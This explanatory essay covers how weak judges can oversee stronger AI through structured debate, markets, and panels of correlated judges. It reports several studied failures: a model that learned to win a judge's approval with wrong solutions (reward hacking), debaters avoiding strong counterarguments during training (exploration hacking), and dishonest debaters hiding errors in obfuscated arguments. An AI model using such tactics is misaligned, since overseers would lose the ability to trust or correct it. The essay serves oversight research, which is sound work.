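# Structured Debate and Market Aggregation as Ways to Oversee AI with Many Weak Judges

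## Many weak judges and two ways to pool their judgments

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let limited judges, either people or smaller AI models, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers want such methods because AI systems now produce code, proofs and analysis faster than anyone can read them, and most readers couldn't check some of that work however long they had. One response is to pool the judgments of many judges. They can do this through argument, either by listening to AI systems argue or by debating one another. They can also place bets, and the price of a bet is then read as the group's estimate. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all have some evidence about which approach works better for overseeing AI, and when, though they gathered much of it for other purposes.

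Suppose a turbine manufacturer asks an AI system whether a new alloy is fit for turbine blades. The system delivers a 300-page report whose key claim is that blades made of the alloy will last 20,000 hours at operating temperature. A full test would take more than two years, so the manufacturer gives the report to nine reviewers, including a metallurgist, a statistician and someone who has run turbines for decades. None of them can follow the whole argument from raw data to conclusion. Each is right about two times in three on claims of this kind.

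Each reviewer is a weak judge, a person or model that evaluates an AI output but cannot reliably check it alone. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) introduced the topic of scalable oversight with much the same situation, in which an AI writes a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation and the people who asked for it don't understand the science well enough to say whether it is correct.

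The reviewers' mistakes are probably partly systematic, so asking more people may not be enough to correct them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual sources of systematic error in human raters: odd prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, and moral blind spots. It leaves open whether it helps to pool several raters' judgments, weight them by the raters' confidence, or let raters talk before they rate.

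### A verdict does two jobs

The reviewers are first of all deciding whether to accept this report, and the manufacturer either makes the blades or it doesn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person having to accept or reject one model's answer as the common situation once an AI system is in use.

The AI's developer can also use the verdict as a training reward, so that the system learns to produce more of whatever the reviewers approved. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore describes scalable oversight as two problems, catching a model when it says something false and finding a training method under which honesty is the model's best policy.

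These jobs can come apart, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems and used a smaller model as the judge. They sampled the judge's verdict on each solution eight times, and the fraction of favourable verdicts became the reward, so six votes out of eight paid 0.75. In the version without any debate, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers, after an early peak, fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. (The judge model could solve about 66% of the problems itself, close to the reviewers' two in three, though solving a problem and judging someone else's solution are different skills.)

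If the same rule sets the AI's reward in the turbine case, a six-to-three vote in its favour gives a reward of 0.67. A panel can reach the right decision as long as most reviewers vote correctly, but the reward reflects every vote, including those cast for bad reasons. Over thousands of reports, the AI tends to learn to win votes by appealing to those reasons. So a panel that judges ordinary reports well may still train the AI poorly.

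The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A method that makes judges more likely to approve answers could therefore do harm even if it doesn't change their overall accuracy.

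Most of the evidence comes from experiments, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Three meanings of "debate"

Researchers use the word "debate" for at least three procedures, and people who cite the results do not always notice.

In **structured debate**, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers under fixed rules and a judge picks the winner. One debater would argue that the blades will last and the other that they won't. The nine reviewers would read the exchange and vote, without ever needing to meet.

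**Multi-agent debate** has no judge, and no model has to defend a side. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a procedure in which several models answer the same question and explain their reasoning. Each then reads a summary of the others' responses and answers again, for a set number of rounds, and the majority answer in the last round wins. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of the conversation, and found that majority voting accounts for most of the gain. One copy of a small Qwen model averaged about 72% across the benchmarks, while a majority vote without conversation reached 77%.

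That result isn't evidence about whether structured debate adds much beyond voting. The voters in that experiment produced the answers themselves, whereas the turbine reviewers could not have written the report and need help judging it. Elasky and colleagues separate the two procedures for a similar reason.

The third procedure is **deliberation**, in which the judges discuss the question among themselves before voting or instead of voting. A protocol can include both structured debate and deliberation, which makes them easy to confuse but also lets an experimenter measure them one after the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with human participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of a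 strong AI model, and chose again. Some participants then discussed the question in small groups with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes.

In these groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the AI debate, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Among participants who judged alone, the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain. Participants in the comparison condition, a consultancy in which a single AI argues for one answer, did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). It is therefore fair to say that debate helped in this study and that discussion added nothing. However, the participants were laypeople judging short arguments, and it would be rash to expect the same figures from metallurgists with a 300-page report.

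### Three meanings of "market"

The familiar kind is a **crowd trading for money**. In a prediction market, people trade a claim that pays, say, one dollar if a stated answer proves correct. If the claim on "the blades last 20,000 hours" trades at 70 cents, an onlooker can read the price as a 70% probability. The Iowa Electronic Markets worked this way for elections, and Polymarket and Kalshi do today at much larger volumes. Traders choose whether to take part, and each trade needs somebody on the other side.

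In an **automated scoring-rule market**, participants trade with a program instead of with each other. The program always quotes a price, trades with anyone at that price, and uses a formula to move the price after each trade. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Such a market can run with very few traders, so it is the natural candidate for a panel of nine.

It also suits experiments with AI traders. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI agents a private signal each and let them trade in an LMSR market on a yes-or-no question. In the two easier set-ups, the typical final price for the right answer was close to 1. In the hardest, which required several layers of reasoning about what the others must know, it was 0.5, no better than chance. Galanis designed the questions so that the three signals together always settled the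 answer. The nine turbine reviewers' combined knowledge may not settle the claim, and in that case a market among them couldn't settle it either.

Another oversight proposal is **market making**, which Evan Hubinger set out in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a human judge will think of a question at the end of the procedure. A second model produces an argument chosen to push the judge's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The first model revises its prediction in response, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The procedure involves no crowd and no money. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the model that produces arguments.

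The market here is an analogy. A trader who could change the odds of an event as well as bet on them would profit most by moving the odds far from the current price, so a price that has stopped moving suggests that no profitable way to move it remains. In this analogy, the odds correspond to the judge's opinion, and the trader's means of changing them correspond to arguments. A stable prediction therefore indicates where the judge would end up after hearing every argument that could sway them.

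For the turbine report, a crowd market's price estimates how likely the blades are to last, while Hubinger's price estimates how likely a reviewer would be to believe they will last after hearing all the arguments. The two match only if those arguments lead the reviewer to the truth, and Hubinger concedes that the procedure could settle at a point where false arguments convince the judge better than true ones. Structured debate, on which Hubinger based the proposal, raises the same concern.

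Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version in which the same language model played both market maker and trader. Each run lasted at most ten judgments and could end earlier if the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of each other. In the Qwen family, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points over the model's first answer. In the GPT family, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, depending on the benchmark. There was no separate judge whose opinion the market maker had to predict, the trader had no private information, and everyone was assumed to act in good faith. The result looks more like evidence that a model can improve its answers under criticism than evidence about markets in the ordinary sense.

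### Hayek and Sunstein

The idea that a price can replace a discussion predates research on AI oversight. Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The knowledge a planner would need never exists in one place, but is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Prices let those people coordinate without collecting the pieces. Hayek's example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and users all over the world economise on it. Hardly any of them knows or needs to know which of the two happened.

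Sunstein (2006), in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)*, compared this directly with discussion. (Jürgen Habermas is the philosopher most closely associated with the view that free, reasoned discussion leads people to sound conclusions.) Sunstein, a legal scholar, expected discussion to fail in several ways. If most of a group of nine reviewers have misread the same chart, talking may make them more confident in the misreading. If the metallurgist speaks first and approves, the next speakers may keep their doubts to themselves, either because they take the metallurgist's view as evidence or because they don't want to look foolish. When later speakers keep doing the same, the result is called a cascade. The group will probably spend its time on the executive summary, which everyone has read, while the one engineer who knows that the test rig drifts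 never mentions it. And a group that leans toward approval at the start may end up favoring it more strongly than the evidence warrants.

*Group Judgments*, an earlier and longer article by Sunstein, attributes the trouble to people holding back what they know, because others' statements seem to carry better information or because of social pressure. Betting is supposed to fix both problems. The engineer who knows about the rig can make money by betting against the claim instead of staying quiet. Sunstein thinks this incentive to reveal private knowledge is the main reason prediction markets are often right.

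Sunstein's argument applies only in part to AI oversight, because it is a case against deliberation, and reviewers in a structured debate can vote without talking to each other. They then have no first speaker to follow and no group to please, though the same misleading argument might fool all nine at once. *Group Judgments* also lists a third option besides deliberation and markets, which is to average people's separate judgments. Deliberation and markets each have to do better than averaging to justify their use, since averaging takes far fewer resources.

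Hayek limited his argument to knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a shipper or an estate agent has. He allowed that for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position. A technical report contains both kinds. Whether the creep equations are right is a question for experts, and a price adds little if one reviewer understands them and eight don't. But a market might draw out local knowledge, such as whether the rig drifts. A bet also has to pay out eventually. That is more than two years away for the blades and may never happen for many AI outputs.

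### What counts as working

Four tests apply to every mechanism here: accuracy, resistance to an adversary, cost per judgment, and whether truth-telling is rewarded.

The obvious measure is accuracy, or how often the pooled verdict is right, but accuracy alone can mislead badly. Sudhir and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models answer many questions correctly (one model they tested chose the right side of grade-school mathematics problems over 90% of the time), so this judge scores very well while providing no oversight.

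The setup includes an adversary because a mechanism that works when everybody behaves well could fail in exactly the cases where people want oversight. The AI that wrote the turbine report may have learned in training to please reviewers, a debater may exploit reviewers' habits, and a trader may have reasons to want the price to be wrong.

Cost matters more when judgments serve as training rewards than when they inform single decisions, because training needs verdicts on many outputs. Nine experts could spend a week on one important report, but nobody can pay for that a hundred thousand times, so even small savings per verdict matter. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttal rounds from their debates made no measurable difference to the judge, so a single critique of the answer gave most of the benefit with less computation.

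Whether a mechanism rewards truth-telling is a question about the AI's incentives, and Sudhir and colleagues offer a way to measure it, the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. Suppose the reviewers end at 0.8 when the AI defends a true claim about the blades and at 0.6 when it defends a false one. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29, so the AI is rewarded slightly more for honesty. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the AI gets the same reward for lying. In a small experiment on grade-school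 mathematics, with one judge model and 100 questions, Sudhir and colleagues found that structured debate rewarded truth-telling more than any other protocol they tried. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer without hearing from any AI.

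## Independence: how many opinions a panel really contains

The usual case for asking nine reviewers instead of one comes from the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its premises. The question has two possible answers, and one is correct regardless of what the judges think. Each judge has the same chance of picking the correct answer, and that chance is above one half. The judges' errors are independent, so learning that the metallurgist erred doesn't change the probability that the statistician did too. If these premises hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows through odd sizes, which avoid ties, and its chance of being right approaches 1.

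The gain is large even for a small panel. Each turbine reviewer is right two times in three, and the majority of nine is wrong when four or fewer of them are right:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) (2/3)^k (1/3)^(9−k) for k = 0 to 4 = 2,851 / 19,683 ≈ 14.5%

One reviewer alone would be wrong 33.3% of the time, and a majority of three 25.9%.

If the reviewers are independent, the vote count also shows how likely the majority is to be right. Each reviewer is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so each vote of margin doubles the odds in the majority's favor. A five-to-four majority has odds of 2 to 1, no better than a single reviewer. Six to three gives 8 to 1, and nine to nothing gives 512 to 1. But nine independent reviewers would be unanimous on only about 2.6% of claims. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out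 that large panels of independent, competent advisers usually look divided, so disagreement alone doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. More agreement than independence predicts is more worrying. Easy questions can produce it, but if they don't explain all of it, the judges probably share their mistakes.

### Counting correlated judges

Survey statisticians have long had a way to discount answers that overlap, and it works for judges too. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. If a judge errs with probability e, the variance of that score is e(1−e), and the average over N independent judges has variance e(1−e)/N. Now let every pair of judges have error correlation ρ. Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs adds ρe(1−e) to the variance of the total, so the variance of the average becomes

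e(1−e)/N × [1 + (N−1)ρ].

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

The formula gives N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. Ten judges with ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent judges. Dividing the top and bottom by N turns the formula into 1 / (ρ + (1−ρ)/N), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.7 that limit is about 1.43, so adding any number of judges after the tenth contributes less than 0.06 of an independent judge in total.

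A correlation of 0.7 is high, but a real panel has reached it. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.71 among 13 AI judges on one dataset with reference labels from an AI model, and 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number measures evidence and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. The number also rests on an average, which can hide a cluster of judges who fail together. In one test, they relabelled a fifth of the questions so that the errors fell where a group of judges with a shared bias had voted together. The average correlation between votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so by this measure the panel had become more independent. Yet its verdicts got worse, and only 79% of the best-supported decisions were right.

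### Why judges err together

Nine reviewers who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes, because their votes may have a common cause.

Reviewers can make the same mistake because of shared ignorance. If the test rig drifted and the report leaves this out, even nine excellent reviewers will probably approve the claim. Replacing them with nine others wouldn't help, because the new reviewers would lack the same evidence. Shared training can also cause a common error, when reviewers have the evidence but all misapply the same rule of thumb in the same place. A different kind of judge might help in that case. Reviewers can also sway one another after forming their own views, as Sunstein feared. A secret ballot prevents this, but it doesn't correct errors caused by shared ignorance or training.

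AI models are especially likely to share training, since their developers use much of the same text and similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects in more than 350 models. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These percentages are not values of ρ, and some of the agreement may simply come from one wrong option being more tempting than the others. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design.

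One model's answers served as the answer key for grading the other models. This judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. The second error is the bigger problem for scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model it grades.

### Panels of AI judges, measured

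*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators chose counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

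Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns who voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best member alone. On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, roughly 0.02% would have been wrong.

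Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so the right answer was sometimes debatable. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

Kohli found that reweighting the judges did little for the correlated panel. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. Reweighting can help when judges are independent. If their accuracies are also known, the best weight for each judge is log(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is that judge's accuracy. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. The ideal weights let the best expert outvote everyone else,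 which raises accuracy to 90%.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found much the same with smaller models. It tested 16 judges on eight benchmarks, with 64,824 verdicts for each configuration. The ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the best five judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. Letting three judges criticise one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. However, all the judges could see a reference answer, so they only had to recognise a match, which is easier than judging a report that nobody can check.

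A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) pooled 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, and the panel beat each of its members even though its effective number was only about 2.6. Comparing a panel with the best judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers.

### How many approvals to require

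A panel doesn't have to decide by simple majority. A manufacturer that fears a failed blade more than a lost sale could require seven approvals out of nine, or all nine. If each reviewer would approve a bad report one time in three, nine independent reviewers would all approve it only once in 19,683 times. Requiring unanimity protects less when reviewers share errors, and Li and Hai (2026) worked out how much less in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

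In their model, a judge's verdict depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all judges and partly the judge's own. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation *r*, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*r*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The correlation *r* between hidden scores is generally higher than the correlation ρ between the errors themselves.) Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. For pairs of openly available models from different families, *r* averaged about 0.6. At that value, an unlimited supply of judges who are each right two times in three would still be wrong 29% of the time.

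Li and Hai estimated the correlation separately for good and bad items, because judges may share more mistakes on one kind than on the other. If they share more on bad items, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than a large majority with a few dissenters. All nine judges may approve a flawed report because they overlook the same flaw, while a sound report usually draws at least one objection. This is probably not the normal case, since the average correlations were nearly equal (0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones), though the gap was larger for individual pairs of models.

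They then chose thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. A threshold that accounted for which mistake was more harmful, but still assumed independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the harm of each kind of mistake, which is simpler than measuring correlations. When verdicts serve as training rewards and approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, this favours requiring more than a bare majority to approve an answer.

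### When most judges are wrong

Condorcet's other demanding premise is that each judge is right more than half the time. If judges are right even slightly less than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the panel grows. For example, if each turbine reviewer has only a one in three chance of judging a claim correctly, a single reviewer is wrong 66.7% of the time, and the majority vote of nine reviewers is wrong 85.5% of the time.

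*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) calls questions of this kind deceptive. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Another is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which is easy for people but has misled language models.

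Such questions may be common in difficult fields. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from small Qwen and Llama models. Separate draws from one model on one question don't influence each other, so this is a fairly clean test of the premise about chance. Taking the most common answer was less accurate than a single draw on 56.6% of the questions for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31% respectively, because a minority of questions gained a lot. These were weak models on very hard questions. A strong model would surely lose accuracy on a smaller share of questions, but its average would hide those losses in the same way.

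Misleading questions also explain much of what the formula counts as correlation. Suppose four turbine reports in five are straightforward, and each reviewer is right about them three times in four. The other one in five has a misleading chart, and each reviewer is right about it one time in three. Each reviewer is still right two times in three overall, and none has spoken to another. But their errors have a correlation of 1/8, so the nine reviewers count as 4.5 independent ones, and the majority is wrong on 21% of reports instead of the 14.5% expected if their errors were independent. An infinitely large panel would be wrong on 20%, the share of reports with a misleading chart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result: a very large group is right about as often as the evidence available to it supports the right answer.

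### Why debates and markets face the same limit

Combining judgments differently doesn't add to what the judges know. Li and Hai proved that, in their model, correlated errors leave some loss under every rule that uses only the votes. A market price can reflect more than votes do, because confident traders can stake more. But if all nine reviewers have misread the same chart, they will bet the same way, and the confident ones will push the price further in the wrong direction.

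A mechanism can escape the limit only by changing what the judges know or how they read it. A market might pay somebody to inspect the test rig. In a structured debate, one debater might point out what is wrong with the chart. That could raise each reviewer's accuracy above one half on the reports where a large panel does most harm, and adding reviewers would then help again. But all nine would read the same exchange, and a debater might learn to steer them toward mistakes they share. Multi-agent debate has a similar problem. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can lock in a wrong answer when models' errors are highly correlated.

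### What diversity has been measured to buy

Diversity here means weakly correlated errors, which *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes from a spread of answers. By this definition, asking the same model again adds almost no diversity. In Li and Hai's data, the typical correlation between hidden scores for repeated samples of one model was 1.00. Different prompts didn't help Kohli's panel either, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

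Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one would expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a worthwhile difference. But the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels by asking them which of two responses was better, using the same questions for each panel. Their strongest panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The correlations and effective numbers below are for RewardBench, the first of two datasets.

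| Panel | Judges | ρ | Effective number | Majority right, RewardBench | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All six strong models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

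Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, and the mixed panel did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the strong models had little advantage. On RewardBench, the three strong models did better alone, even though they counted as only 1.4 judges. They were right 92% of the time on average, which outweighed the benefit of more varied but mediocre opinions. Diversity seems to help mainly when no judge is much better than the rest, which is also when people are most likely to want a panel.

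People may be more diverse than models. Kohli estimated an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 for groups of ten human annotators, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison is biased in the humans' favor, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared was not counted as a mistake. In forecasting, where events determine the correct answer, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The experiment used only 31 questions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

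## Structured debate and what it requires of the judge

If nine reviewers have all misread the same chart, a tenth will probably misread it too. An AI system that earns a reward for exposing the mistake might show it to them, and structured debate is meant to create that reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the original rules:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
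2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The two answers may be the same, so the rules don't force either debater to lie. After training, the developer can stop at the second step and use the answer.

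In the turbine case, one debater, the defender, backs the 20,000-hour claim, and the other, the challenger, disputes it. The challenger says the thermometer on the test rig read too high, so the blades ran cooler than the report states. The defender replies that technicians recalibrated it every month. The challenger points out that the calibration log has no entry after March, while the long tests began in April. A reviewer can now settle the matter by opening the log.

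This exchange ignores nearly everything in the 300 pages, as Irving and colleagues intended. All the possible points and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each has picked its best available reply at every turn, so the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score. A debater that switches to a new line of argument therefore has to lose, because switching amounts to admitting that the first line failed.

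### Why honesty should win

The argument for debate depends on three premises, about lies, the judge and training, and it fails if any of them is false.

Debate assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting it. Irving and colleagues tried this with a game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge didn't. The players could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel to the judge. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and would then have to explain why there was no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult, though they ran no formal test. A lie about a photograph has to fit many surrounding facts that both players can see, but it's less clear that a lie about creep at high temperature does.

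The judge has to be able to settle the small dispute at the end, which requires much less than understanding the report. But people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a challenger may not be able to change their minds. Judges also have to apply an unfamiliar rule, under which a debater loses if its opponent refutes one of its points, even when its other points sound convincing.

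Finally, training has to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could win more often by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues describe how this can fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it, after which one could start lying and win for a while. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a second failure, exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. The researchers know of no reliable way to rule this out.

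The 2018 paper tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two game-playing programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, it was right 88.9% of the time. The program arguing for the false digit had to name that digit in advance. This rule accounted for a good deal of the improvement, since the judge was right only 74.4% of the time when the program could change its answer during the game.

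### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also worked out how hard a question debate could settle if both debaters played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P alone. If one AI system supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, the range widens to NP, the questions whose positive answers have a proof that is quick to check. A reply from a challenger takes the judge up another level, as does each further exchange. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches all of PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time.

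Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can catch a false claim. There are six primes from 0 to 15. If the defender claims seven, it must split that count between the two halves of the range. It reports four primes below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. At least one half must be false, since two true counts would add up to the true total. The challenger picks the false half, and the defender splits it again, reporting one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The challenger picks 12 to 15, then 14 to 15, then 15 alone. The defender is now claiming that 15 is prime, and it loses because the judge can see that 15 is 3 times 5.

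The judge has done four additions and checked whether one number is prime. Each extra split doubles the range, so 100 splits would cover about 10³⁰ numbers, and the judge would still check only one.

The weak point is that the challenger has to identify which half is false. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can count the primes in each half. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy, and they don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

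### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limits that a dishonest opponent can exploit. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for these obfuscated arguments.

The standard example again involves primes. Let *x* be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test can show that *x* is not prime without finding either factor, so both debaters know this. The defender nevertheless claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers below *x* into a thousand intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. At most two of the thousand assertions are false. To find a false one, the challenger would have to factor *x*, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If it guesses,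 it will almost certainly pick a true assertion.

Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. If a challenger loses whenever it can't locate the error, false arguments of this kind win, but if it can win just by insisting that an error exists somewhere, long true arguments lose as well. A dishonest defender of the turbine report could exploit this by basing the 20,000-hour figure on a thousand small material constants, one of which is wrong.

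### Protocols that limit obfuscation

**Doubly-efficient debate** removes the splitting. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has the defender write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger names a wrong step, and the judge looks only at that one. In the basic version, with a judge who never errs, the honest debater always wins using polynomial computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments also stays fixed however long the argument gets.

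This requires the complete argument to exist and be short enough to write down. For the turbine report, the argument would have to justify every reading, every line of analysis code and every choice of model. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the version a person could check may be far too long for any AI system to produce, even when the version another AI could check is short.

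**Prover-estimator debate** still splits claims into subclaims but no longer asks the challenger to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the defender the prover and the challenger the estimator. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until the judge checks the last one. In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous ones in the direction the prover named.

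Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and both systems know that exactly one is false, but neither can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. It can also reject the whole argument, because the argument needs all ten to be true. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges the 90% estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero. An honest prover would know that all ten were true and would gain 0.1 every time. So the dishonest prover gains nothing on average from obfuscation, because it doesn't know where its own error is either.

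The protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the error correlation between judges.) Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could hide a large error in the conclusion by making small errors in many subclaims. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims.

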